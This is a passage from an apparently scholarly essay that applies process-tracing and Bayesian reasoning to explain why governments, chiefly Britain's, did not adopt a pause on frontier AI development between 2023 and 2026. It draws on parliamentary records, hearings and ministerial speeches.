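The reasons officials give in private are more informative than public ones but harder to obtain, and they can still mislead. An official who privately says that a pause would lead to job losses may have got the estimate from a company. The statement would then fit the growth explanation, but the lobbying explanation might also be true. To tell whether lobbying played a part, a researcher would have to find out where the estimate came from and whether the ministry held that view before it met the company.

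Each explanation predicts what would change a government's mind, and this is its most useful prediction if events test it. If a supposed obstacle disappears and the government's position stays the same, that obstacle was probably not the only one. For example, a Chinese offer of a joint pause would test the China explanation better than American speeches about Chinese ambitions. Such tests are imperfect because governments take time to change course and another obstacle may have appeared in the meantime.

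What a government did after rejecting a pause is also evidence of why it rejected one. Wang (2026), a philosopher of science, argues that different causes can produce the same general type of outcome but usually give it different features, so researchers can check which explanation's predictions match those features. In this case, the shared outcome is that no government adopted a pause, and the features are what each government did instead. A government that thought company thresholds made a pause unnecessary would be expected to care whether companies keep to them. One that feared losing its lead to China would be expected to protect that lead in other ways, such as restricting chip exports even when that hurts its own companies. Wang calls this method only a partial solution, and it works less well for governments that did several things at once, as most did.

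### Putting numbers on the evidence

Collier's four tests treat the link between an explanation and a piece of evidence as all or nothing, though he says researchers should use them as a guide and not apply them rigidly. In practice, a clue may be fairly likely under one explanation and somewhat less likely under another. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, replace the tests with explicit probability calculations. They demonstrate the method on an earlier study by Fairfield, which had used process-tracing tests to examine how governments tax economic elites in unequal democracies.

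A probability here is not a frequency. Nobody can rerun 2023 a thousand times and count how often Britain proposes a moratorium. Fairfield and Charman treat a probability as a rational degree of belief, given the limited information that people have. Evidence changes that belief according to a rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. For two rival explanations *A* and *B* and a piece of evidence *E*:

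odds of *A* against *B* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* if *A* is true) / P(*E* if *B* is true)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

Suppose a member of parliament asks a minister about a moratorium, and the minister cites competitiveness and never mentions scaling policies. Suppose also that the probability of this answer is 0.6 if the China explanation is true and 0.2 if the scaling-policy explanation is true (both numbers are invented). The second probability is lower because a minister influenced by scaling policies would more likely have mentioned company safeguards. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now favour the China explanation by 3 to 1.

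This calculation assumes that ministers usually give their real reasons. If they often don't, a minister persuaded by scaling policies might still talk about competitiveness because voters like to hear it. If that raises the second probability to 0.4, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and even odds become only 1.5 to 1. If ministers were equally likely to give this answer whatever their real reasons, both probabilities would be 0.6 and the answer would not change the odds.

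A minister's silence about scaling policies is evidence that the minister did not rely on them only to the extent that a minister who did would have mentioned them. Silence in a 40-page strategy for frontier AI is therefore much stronger evidence than silence in a 30-second reply, where even a minister who relied on scaling policies could easily leave them out.

Comparing only two explanations can also mislead. "Competitiveness" could refer to growth as easily as to China. Suppose the minister's answer has a probability of 0.7 under the growth explanation, and all three explanations started out equally probable. With the original figure of 0.2 for scaling policies, the probabilities become 47% for growth, 40% for China and 13% for scaling policies. The answer is still evidence against the scaling-policy explanation, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two.

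Each of the four tests corresponds to a different combination of probabilities. An appendix to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* describes the properties of each test. The figures in this table are again invented, and each row starts from even odds.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if its rival is true | Odds if the evidence turns up | Odds if it does not |
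|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 to 1 | 1 to 20 |

With these figures, a hoop test is most informative when an explanation fails it, and a smoking-gun test when an explanation passes it. If pretexts are common, the minister's answer is exactly as strong as the straw-in-the-wind evidence.

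A researcher can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence if they are independent. If five ministers independently gave the same answer, each with a ratio of 3, even odds would become 243 to 1. But ministers often speak from a shared briefing. If all five were repeating one agreed line, the last four answers would add nothing and the odds would be only 3 to 1. It is easy to count the same evidence more than once in official documents, because a phrase that one civil servant drafted can turn up in speeches, press releases and parliamentary answers for years.

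The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A reader who initially thought scaling policies were four times as likely as China to be the cause would still favour them by 4 to 3 after the minister's original answer. Two people can therefore interpret a document the same way and still disagree about the cause. More evidence should bring their conclusions closer, provided they agree on how likely that evidence is under each explanation.

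Bayesian analysis makes researchers state their guesses as probabilities. A researcher who says that a speech "strongly suggests" fear of China has made the same kind of guess without showing it. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022), a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, credits the political scientist Macartan Humphreys with the point that Bayesian analysis exposes judgments that analysts had to make anyway. Nobody can defend choosing 0.6 over 0.5 as the probability of a minister's answer, and exact figures may make guesswork look scientific, but the analysis also shows which judgments affect the conclusion. Here it depends mostly on how often ministers give pretexts, so a study comparing ministers' public and private reasons for past decisions would be more useful than another dozen speeches.

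### Causes that work together

The odds calculation assumes that only one of the competing explanations can be true. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science, although most guidance on process tracing deals only with them. She identifies three other relationships between explanations, which she calls coincident, congruent and inclusive. Explanations related in these ways can both be true, so evidence for one may not count against the other.

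To show that this affects conclusions, Zaks re-examined a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France nearly went to war over a post in Sudan. She found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once a researcher allowed for these other relationships. An investigator of the AI pause should therefore ask how two explanations are related before treating a document that supports one as evidence against the other.

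Some of the six causes could operate at the same time. A defence ministry might object to a pause because of China while the finance ministry independently objects because of growth. Proof of one objection would then neither support nor rule out the other. The causes can also differ between countries, so a finding about Washington is no evidence against a different explanation for London.

One cause can also work through another. AI companies may persuade a finance ministry that a pause would be ruinous, in which case lobbying works through the belief in growth. Or a government that has already ruled out a pause for the sake of growth may adopt scaling policies to answer public worry, in which case the belief in growth works through those policies.

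An investigator can handle these combinations by treating each one as a separate explanation. Suppose the candidates are growth alone, scaling policies alone, and growth working through scaling policies, and that all three start out equally likely. The investigator then finds a briefing note advising a minister to avoid a halt that would deter investment and to offer company thresholds instead. Using invented numbers again, let the probability of such a note be 0.1 under each simple explanation and 0.5 under the combined one. The note doesn't help distinguish the two simple explanations, because the ratio between them is 1, but it raises the probability of the combined explanation from one third to about 71%.

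Even then, scaling policies may not have made a difference. The minister might have refused a pause anyway and used the thresholds as an excuse, or might have given in to pressure for a pause without the thresholds to offer instead. The note is consistent with both possibilities. To tell which is right, a researcher would look for evidence of what the minister planned to say before the thresholds became available and how much pressure the minister was under.

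Lukes (2021), in *Power*, describes a similar difficulty. Suppose two people each have enough influence to make a third change course, and both use it at the same moment. Each has exercised power in one sense, but neither has made a difference, because the other's influence would have been enough. Lukes thinks it pointless to ask which of the two produced the change.

The lack of an AI pause may be overdetermined. If fear of China and the desire for growth were each enough to stop a government, removing either one would have left the outcome unchanged. Both could have been at work without either being necessary. This is a particular problem for the scaling-policy explanation, which claims that company policies made a difference to at least one government. Proof that officials believed in the policies would not establish that claim if another obstacle would have stopped that government anyway.

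### Explaining something that did not happen

Process tracing is easiest when someone makes a decision and leaves evidence of it. If a government never considered a pause, there may be no draft that someone cut it from and no meeting where someone rejected it. The timing and people columns in the table of predictions would then be empty for every explanation.

Political science got its vocabulary for this problem from Bachrach and Baratz's *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). They objected that scholars who studied power only by watching decisions overlooked the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues. In their account, a non-decision occurs when prevailing values, accepted procedures and existing power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding not to act, because the system's existing bias keeps the grievance out without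 anyone having to refuse it.

Their example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators had serious grievances but did not raise them, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled questions by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders belonged to a profession. The administrators decided to keep quiet, but nobody else ever made a decision about their complaints. An official would be in the same position if they privately thought a pause worth studying but left it out of a paper because they expected ministers to laugh. The paper would contain no sign of that choice.

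#### Crenson's comparison of cities

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length, Matthew Crenson tried to study such an absence systematically by asking why many American cities had not made dirty air a political issue. He compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. US Steel dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its controls.

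According to Crenson, US Steel hardly had to do anything to keep air pollution from emerging as an issue in Gary for years, because people there knew its reputation for power and anticipated how it would react. When campaigners did approach the company, its executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but took no position. One campaigner thought an open fight would have achieved more. Crenson then checked the pattern using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power.

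His findings make the lobbying explanation harder to test. If ministers drop a pause because they expect AI companies to move abroad, the companies never need to lobby them, and a log of meetings with lobbyists would be empty. That would weaken the claim that companies pressed ministers directly, but not the claim that the companies' economic importance deterred ministers. To test the second claim, a researcher would look for evidence of officials discussing how the companies might react.

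Crenson also found that one issue can displace another. Where business and industrial development was a local concern, people tended to ignore dirty air. He linked this to the way pollution control concentrates costs on industry, which resists strongly, and spreads benefits so thinly across the population that support stays weak. An AI pause would distribute costs and benefits similarly. A government focused on growth might never discuss one, even if nobody in it had argued that a pause would cost too much.

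#### Objections to the idea of non-decisions

Critics asked how anyone could study an event that did not take place. Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many alternatives that did not happen, and objected to outsiders choosing ones that matter to them but not to the community's own members. He accepted studying outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get. An AI pause meets that condition because tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for one, so a researcher need not invent a hidden demand.

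Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, argued that the idea of non-decisions rested on unrealistic assumptions, required data that researchers could hardly ever get, and did not support sensible conclusions even with that data. He thought people could adapt the idea to various ideological perspectives because the possible non-decisions are endless. He also complained that Bachrach and Baratz had defined the term too broadly for it to be useful. By 1970 they defined a non-decision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests, which Wolfinger took to cover every time the decision-maker wins. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, added that the term confused covert control by particular people with the general bias of a political system.

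If a company's allies quietly kept an AI pause off an agenda, that would be covert control and would support the lobbying explanation. If officials never thought of a pause because governments habitually regard new technology as good, that would be bias, and nobody in particular would be responsible. Calling both non-decisions would leave the cause unidentified. Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition of a non-decision is more useful here than their later wording, which would include an open refusal.

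In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a non-decision is invisible, but argued that researchers can observe the unmet grievance and the bias that blocks it. For decisions that are made, they expected critics to object that explaining why people comply would require mind-reading, and replied that courts infer intent from behaviour. Lukes adds that somebody may have exercised power even when this is hard to show. He requires researchers to have grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and to identify how someone or something prevented them.

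In Lukes's view, Crenson met both requirements better than most. It is safe to assume that people would rather not breathe poisoned air, and East Chicago shows what a similar city did without a single dominant company. But Gary and East Chicago also differed in their party organisations, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Lukes also notes that the assumption about people's wishes holds only if clean air would not put them out of work, and that a fuller explanation would need other institutional and ideological factors.

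Both requirements are harder to meet for an AI pause. The danger is disputed and the cost is potentially large, so nobody can assume that a well-informed public would want one. More seriously, no government has adopted a pause, so there is no counterpart to East Chicago that researchers could use to learn which conditions make one possible.

Researchers can use weaker comparisons. *Negative Case Selection* notes that Tannenwald supported her argument about the nuclear taboo by examining Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the United States did use the weapons. The equivalent here would be a case where a government restricted AI or another promising technology. Washington's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models is a candidate, because it burdened a leading American company despite the race with China. The files on that order might show what overcame the usual objections. The case would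 only partly substitute for a pause, since the order did not restrict training.

A government can also be compared with itself over time. If its officials discussed a halt in the summer of 2023 and stopped soon after they read the first scaling policy, that would suggest the policy caused the change, unless something else happened in the same weeks. In Britain, the government was also preparing to host the Bletchley summit at that time, which gave it a reason to avoid proposals that would keep companies or other countries away. A sequence of dated drafts might separate these two influences, though monthly records could not.

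### Which records would help

Published texts are weak evidence of motives because several people with different reasons usually approve them, and because the writers choose reasons that will persuade the audience. A government would be quite likely to praise responsible scaling whether scaling policies had convinced it or merely given it a public justification, so a statement of that kind has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even a long public record of such statements may barely change the odds between the two explanations.

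A document's absence from the public record is even weaker evidence. In the hoop test from the table of invented probabilities, a certain document is 0.95 likely to exist if the explanation is true and 0.5 likely if its rival is. A researcher who has the complete file and doesn't find the document should lower the odds that the explanation is true from even to 1 to 10. But suppose only one in ten such documents ever becomes public. The chance of not finding it in the public record is then 0.905 if the explanation is true and 0.95 if its rival is, so the odds fall only to about 1 to 1.05.

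Published texts are more useful for establishing dates, although officials may have heard of an idea in private before anyone published it. A statement can also be strong evidence when it is awkward for the person making it. Ministers gain little by publicly admitting that they feared upsetting investors, so a minister who admitted this would be more believable than one who claimed to be protecting the nation.

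Successive drafts with tracked changes would be the best records for testing most of the explanations. They can show when a pause was removed from a paper, what replaced it and who made the edit, which is direct evidence on two of the predictions. If the same edit removed a moratorium and added thresholds, that would favour the view that thresholds replaced the moratorium over the view that it was simply refused. Drafts can mislead if the argument took place by telephone and a junior official only typed in the result.

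Briefing notes are better evidence of a government's reasons. Officials use them to set out a minister's options, often including some they advise against, and to suggest what the minister should say if asked. A note that gives one reason in its analysis and another in its suggested answer would show the gap between private and public reasons on which the Bayesian example depended. Even the analysis is not completely candid, because officials write to persuade ministers and know that the note may later become public.

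Meeting logs show who met ministers and when, but ministers meet AI companies so often that some meeting will precede almost any decision. The logs are therefore most useful for testing the lobbying explanation when combined with policy drafts. If a draft changes two days after a company's visit and the new text repeats the company's wording, the change is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Interviews may be the only way to learn about an idea that an official never wrote down. But Bachrach and Baratz wrote, in a passage that Wolfinger cites, that direct questioning would be of little use, because the people involved may be unaware of what happened, wish to hide it or be preoccupied with having lost. Officials also know how events turned out, and some who dealt with AI in 2023 have since taken jobs with AI companies. An interviewer could reduce these problems by talking separately to people on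 different sides, asking what they did in a particular week rather than why the government acted as it did, and checking the answers against their diaries and emails.

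## What the official documents show, 2023 to 2026

The easiest period to start testing the scaling-policy explanation is the spring and summer of 2023, when officials knew about the open letter but no company had yet published a scaling policy.

### Before the first scaling policy

The British government answered the open letter twice on 17 April 2023, in written replies to questions in Parliament. In one reply, Paul Scully, then a technology minister, mentioned doubts about whether some signatures were genuine and said that researchers whose work the letter cited had apparently raised concerns. He also wrote that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". But the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

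Scully then said that the government had published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, with principles such as safety and fairness, and would set up a central team to monitor future risks. He called this "aligned with the calls to action in FLI’s letter" (the Future of Life Institute's letter). He was answering the letter's requests for oversight and left out its request for a pause. The government seems to have offered other measures in place of a pause, which is the outcome that scaling policies are supposed to explain, but it did so five months before any company had a scaling policy. The white paper came out a week after the letter, so officials had presumably written most of it before they heard of the proposed pause. They did not design it as an alternative to a pause, but ministers could use it as one.

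The other question was about the government's plans to seek a six-month pause through the UN Security Council. The Foreign Office replied by referring to the white paper and repeating, almost word for word, Scully's remark about whom the letter was aimed at. It mentioned neither the Council nor a pause. The two departments evidently used one agreed line, so their answers count as a single piece of evidence. Three months later Britain chaired the Security Council's first briefing on AI and used it for a general discussion.

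American senators were more direct. On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the open letter (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked whether AI development should stop for six months. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he would rather delay releasing systems to 100 million people until outsiders had reviewed them. Montgomery wanted companies to prioritize ethics instead of pausing. When Hawley asked her whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards, as the letter argued, she said she was not sure how practical a pause would be.

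The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said, "The world won't wait," adding that scientists elsewhere would not pause and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker said, "There will be no pause." He said that no institution existed that could enforce one and that nobody was pausing. Marcus agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic.

Blumenthal gave a general form of the China explanation. Booker's reason is close to the verification explanation, but he worried about who would enforce a pause, not how anyone would detect cheating. Both men are Democrats, and both spoke four months before the first scaling policy. Republican leaders gave much the same reason as Blumenthal when they refused a slowdown in September 2026. Since both parties used this argument, before scaling policies existed and after Anthropic had weakened its own, it does not seem to depend on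 those policies.

The exchange is also better evidence of motive than a ministerial statement, because the senators were answering a colleague's question, apparently without a script, and neither had to defend an agreed policy. The hearing shows that two influential legislators had considered and dismissed a pause. They spoke only for themselves, so it doesn't establish what the Biden administration thought.

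#### The idea was older than the policies

Altman's answer to Hawley makes the timing test less clear-cut. He said the letter framed the issue wrongly, because what mattered was whether a model passed audits and safety standards, "not a calendar-clock pause". He wasn't sure what everyone would do after stopping for six months. He expected that OpenAI would one day need to pause because it had found something it did not understand, but said this had not happened yet.

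This is the reasoning behind scaling policies. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had suggested a government agency to license any system above a certain level of capability, with specific tests a model would have to pass before release. One example was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Four months later, Anthropic's policy included a similar test.

The scaling-policy explanation fails for these months if it refers to the policies that companies published. It could still hold if it refers to the wider idea that developers should continue until a test finds danger, because senators had heard that idea from Altman, the best-known company head in the field, before they dismissed a pause. Minutes later, Blumenthal made a similar contrast when he accepted "safeguards and protections" but rejected "a flat stop sign". However, he justified this by pointing to foreign rivals,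 an argument he hardly needed to get from Altman. Altman was also recommending a licence that the government could revoke, which is much stronger than a company's promise.

By July 2023, the US government had also begun to accept voluntary promises from AI companies. *The Future is Here* (2023), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring on a second hearing held on 25 July, reports that the Biden administration had just secured voluntary commitments on managing AI's risks. Blumenthal commended the administration for recognising the need to act. This was two months before Anthropic published its scaling policy, which makes it harder to argue that scaling policies started the government's reliance on companies to restrain themselves, though they may have strengthened it.

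#### Whether the early attitude would have lasted

The House of Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of British parliamentary debates, the minister, Viscount Camrose, began by saying that AI could triple growth in the economies that made the best use of it. He acknowledged "the possibility of super-intelligence putting humanity in danger", and listed the government's response as the white paper, £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, and a summit in the autumn. He did not mention a pause. Lord Ravensdale, who had opened the debate, ended it by quoting his eight-year-old child: "We should stop inventing it, Daddy." He said that we should sometimes listen to the wisdom of our children, and that he looked forward to an AI bill.

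Camrose's silence on a moratorium is weaker evidence because no peer pressed him for one. But his speech and Scully's answer together show that before September 2023 the British government wanted the growth, accepted that there were risks, and proposed to regulate lightly while it learned more.

A defender of the scaling-policy explanation can reply that, without scaling policies, the British government might have dropped its early refusal and moved on to a pause by the end of the year. British concern was rising quickly. Scully wrote in April about systems becoming more powerful, and by July Camrose was talking about danger to humanity. On this argument, the policies are one reason the refusal persisted.

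References to a pause became more common in British papers after September, which does little to support the argument that scaling policies closed the subject. The government's October guide for companies included "prepare to pause" among its practices, and the chair's notes from Bletchley in November mentioned a possible pause in some frontier development. Scaling policies may well be why British officials started to write the word at all, in the limited sense of a stop that a company imposes on itself. Only unpublished drafts could show whether they would otherwise have used it in a stronger sense.

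### Scaling language in the papers around Bletchley

British ministers kept citing growth after they adopted the vocabulary of scaling. When Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, reported on the summit to the House of Commons on 9 November 2023, she began with the size of the British AI industry, which she called the world's third largest, and a 688% rise in AI companies basing themselves in Britain in less than a decade (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The order of her points proves little, because ministers often open with good news. But Decision Marketing's *‘Never say never’ but Govt resists fresh calls for AI law* reports that she also warned a Commons committee that a hard regulatory approach could stifle innovation.

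The best documentary support for the scaling-policy explanation is the government's response to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which the committee published on 16 November 2023 as *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The committee had asked for AI legislation within the parliamentary session. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government did not want to rush to legislate and wished to learn more about AI's capabilities and risks first. The response referred to the summit, the government's taskforce, its new AI Safety Institute, its work with the leading companies, and *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the guide that had introduced "responsible capability scaling" three weeks before.

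In this case, the government cited a paper built around scaling policies among its reasons for holding back from an ordinary AI law. The committee had not asked for a pause. The paper was one item in a list of five, and the government valued it as a source of insight. Nobody claimed that company thresholds had dealt with the danger. An official who believed they had would probably have said so, because the committee was asking why the government was waiting.

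A government witness gave a more revealing reason in evidence to a Commons committee published by UK Parliament. The witness said that every nation would have to legislate eventually, but that new models would arrive within six months and a law takes about a year to pass in Britain, so the government had looked for ways to act faster. The open letter was meant to solve a similar problem, since its signatories wanted developers to pause while regulators caught up. The witness instead treated the arrival of the next models as fixed and asked what the government could do before then. This could reflect a non-decision, in which an assumption is so widely shared that nobody has to argue for it, but a minister who had privately ruled out a pause for some other reason would speak the same way.

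In May 2024 the ministers who met in Seoul went a step further and planned shared risk thresholds. Donelan left it to companies to say what they would do on reaching one. The intergovernmental text therefore had thresholds roughly where a supporter of a moratorium would have put a duty to stop. This fits the replacement explanation better than anything else in the diplomatic papers. But 27 governments and the EU had to agree on the wording, and governments that disagree tend to settle for language that commits them to little. They would probably have produced something similar even if most of them had never considered a pause.

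The reasons JD Vance gave for opposing restrictions in Paris in February 2025 did not include company safety policies. If scaling policies affected American thinking, they would have to have done so between the summer of 2023 and the change of administration in January 2025. The relevant period for Britain is longer and includes one minister's reply to a direct question about a moratorium.

### The Lords debate of 29 January 2026

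On 3 December 2025, after two months of growing pressure on the British government, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told an MP in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". He said the AI Security Institute was gathering evidence and that the government would take further steps "where required". A week later the Commons held a debate on AI safety. According to Hansard, Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who opened it, thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare. He warned of human extinction and asked for an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee, but he did not call for a pause. He may have preferred a bill, or he may have judged that a call for a pause would fail.

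Members of the Lords were bolder. On 8 January, according to Hansard, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to promote an international ban. Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium. The record of his debate is the most useful document for comparing the explanations, because the question was specific, ten peers had about four minutes each to answer it, and a minister had to respond.

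Five of the ten supported a moratorium or prohibition (Hansard, 2026), and all five wanted other countries to join. Lord Hunt pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention and Cold War nuclear agreements. Baroness Foster asked for "verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations". Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding rules the only hope, but conceded that they would be hard to agree and harder to enforce. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until machines could combine intelligence with wisdom and love, and people could shut them down safely. Lord Clement-Jones cited the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer as proof that governments can act quickly against a common threat.

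These five speeches are not all independent judgments. Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support, and both quoted the head of Google DeepMind as saying he would back a pause if everyone else did. They may have used the same briefing, as ministers can.

The other five had reasons for doubt, which can be matched to the explanations. A crossbench peer belongs to no party.

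| Peer | View of a moratorium | Main reason | Nearest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baroness Neville-Jones (Conservative) | Highly desirable, but impossible in the short term | The United States under Trump will not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others | None of the six |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) | Against | It would be unenforceable | Verification |
| Lord Stevenson (Labour) | Against | Discovery is part of human nature and governments should not suppress it | Growth, loosely |
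| Lord Patel (crossbench) | Mostly against | Moratoriums do not work, and medicine and clean energy need the technology | Growth |
| Lord Markham (Conservative) | Against a one-sided one | AI is easier to hide than nuclear weapons, and hostile states or terrorists would carry on | Verification, with a variant of the China explanation |

Coding of this kind involves judgment. Lord Patel said he agreed with Lord Hunt about moratoriums, then said a minute or two later that they would not work. Lord Stevenson asked the minister to build on the government's "pro-growth agenda", but his main argument was about curiosity, which no list of causes includes.

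Baroness Neville-Jones's reason does not fit any of the six explanations. She wanted a moratorium but thought another government would block it. If British ministers agree with her, expected opposition from Washington explains Britain's position, and the British government's own views on growth or verification may hardly matter. This would also explain why a country can worry about superintelligence and pay for a large testing institute but never propose a halt.

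Lord Tarassenko said he formed his view after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science. If the government's own specialists thought a moratorium unenforceable, they could have told ministers so, as the verification explanation predicts. One peer's summary of private conversations is weak evidence, but an investigator could follow it up by interviewing the colleagues he spoke to.

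Lord Markham's argument was sincere but poorly supported by the facts. He said that superintelligence needs far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon, so North Korea or al-Qaeda could build it undetected. But frontier training currently takes sites so large that satellites can find them. His fear would be better founded if training became much cheaper, or if someone stole a finished model. Lord Hunt had also asked about an international moratorium, which was not the proposal Lord Markham answered. Nor did Lord Markham name China among the rivals, though it is the only country close to the American frontier.

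None of the five sceptical peers argued that company safety policies made a moratorium unnecessary. If one peer had left this argument out of a four-minute speech, it would mean almost nothing. That all five did means a little more, because they gave several different reasons between them. However, these peers do not make government policy, and only the minister spoke for those who do.

#### The minister's reply

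Baroness Lloyd's reply never mentions a moratorium. Because she closes by appealing to competitiveness, an investigator would code the reply under growth, with rivalry between nations a close second.

In the middle of the speech, Lloyd said of the AI Security Institute's work testing models with the companies that "we think this is the best way to proceed". A reader could take this as the kind of statement to expect if the scaling-policy explanation were correct.

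But Lloyd's account does not include a scaling policy's promise to stop at a stated threshold. She described tests whose findings help companies strengthen their safeguards, but did not say what would happen if a model failed and nobody could fix it. In their 2023 guide, her predecessors had at least told companies to prepare for that. The testing without a stopping rule that remained by 2026 could descend from responsible scaling, minus its most demanding feature, or it could come from the taskforce that Scully mentioned in April 2023, before scaling policies existed.

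She may not have been comparing testing with a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko had just pointed out that the institute tests models only by voluntary agreement, and he asked the government to consider making testing compulsory. Lord Clement-Jones complained that the institute's powers were merely advisory. If she was answering them, "the best way to proceed" meant that co-operation works better than compulsion. A minister had defended the institute in similar terms three days earlier, telling peers that engagement with developers gave it "good insight into what is happening", according to Hansard. Her phrase was probably part of a standard defence of voluntary testing that the government would have used whatever peers had asked about.

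Suppose the chance of hearing something like this phrase is 0.5 if scaling policies shaped the government's view and 0.4 if growth alone did. The two chances are close because a government that owns a respected institute will praise it either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, so the phrase moves even odds only to 5 to 4. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the phrase more than weak evidence.

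### Kendall's "double betrayal" and PauseAI's reply

Lloyd had avoided the subject of a pause. Three months later her colleague Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, raised it in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Kendall (2026) said there had been calls to "Pause AI", including in Parliament, and that "doing so would be a double betrayal", of British talent and of British interests. She said a pause would signal to the world that Britain was closed to new ideas, and would leave the technology "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage".

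The first betrayal in Kendall's speech fits the growth explanation, and the second fits competition between countries, though not with China in particular. Kendall described China's spending on chips and America's spending on drones as parts of the same rivalry, so counting every mention of "other nations" as evidence for the China explanation would misclassify this speech.

PauseAI replied that the UK Technology Secretary had argued against a policy nobody wanted. "No serious advocate is calling for Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally," said Joseph Miller, its director in Britain. He wanted an international agreement to pause frontier systems, and expected Britain to lead it, as the host of the Bletchley summit. The group adds in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that such a pause would not affect narrow systems such as those for medical diagnosis.

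Miller was right about Lord Hunt's question and most of the speeches in that debate, but not about Lord Fairfax's. Lord Fairfax had asked Britain to prevent superintelligence on its own soil, and he listed an international agreement as a separate request, not a condition. A bill drafted by ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel has the same two parts. It would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime and oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. This is still far from shutting down an industry, since companies could go on building everything short of superintelligence. But a minister could reasonably have said that some campaigners wanted Britain to act first.

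Kendall did not make that narrower case. Her objection applies only to a unilateral pause, so her speech is no evidence about why the government has not proposed a coordinated one. She may have misunderstood the request, assumed a coordinated pause was impossible and so answered only the unilateral kind, or picked the version that was easiest to refute. The last two possibilities point to different causes. If ministers think agreement is impossible, the explanation lies with Washington and Beijing or with the difficulty of verification. If they would dislike a pause even with full agreement, economic growth is the better candidate.

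Kendall's silence about company safety policies is more informative than Lloyd's because she was giving a full-length speech on AI and national security. She discussed Anthropic's Mythos model and praised the AI Security Institute for testing the company's claims about the model's hacking abilities, but she said nothing about what any company had promised to do with the results. If she had thought that company thresholds made a pause unnecessary, this speech was a natural place to say so.

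### After Anthropic dropped its pledge

In February 2026, between Lloyd's reply and Kendall's speech, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it could not meet its own safeguards. This is close to a test of whether governments had not taken up a pause because companies promised to stop at dangerous thresholds. If that was the reason, losing the best-known promise should have worried them, and they might have asked Anthropic to restore it, written it into law, or reconsidered a pause.

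| Date | Occasion | What the British government said |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Narayan's written answer | Gather evidence on superintelligence, and take further steps where required |
| 26 January 2026 | Questions in the Lords | Regulate most AI at the point of use, and learn from work with developers |
| 29 January 2026 | Lloyd's reply | Test models in collaboration with companies, and stay competitive |
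| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge | |
| 28 April 2026 | Kendall's speech | A pause would betray British talent and interests |
| 20 May 2026 | Exchange in the Commons | The AI action plan is on track and AI is raising productivity |

The British government did not move towards a pause, and its tone hardened. When an opposition MP asked in the May exchange where the government's AI bill was, the minister replied that the government had delivered 75% of its action plan and that productivity was recovering, according to Hansard. No minister in these exchanges treated Anthropic's change as a gap that the state now had to fill.

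The United States issued an order against Anthropic in June, but as far as the company understood, it concerned a way to bypass two models' safeguards, not the pledge. In September, Trump could have used the White House accord to restore the lost commitment but did not.

There was some movement among legislators. In September, Chi Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. But the attack on Hugging Face is more likely to have prompted her question than the February change, and she was asking about legal requirements in general, not a pause.

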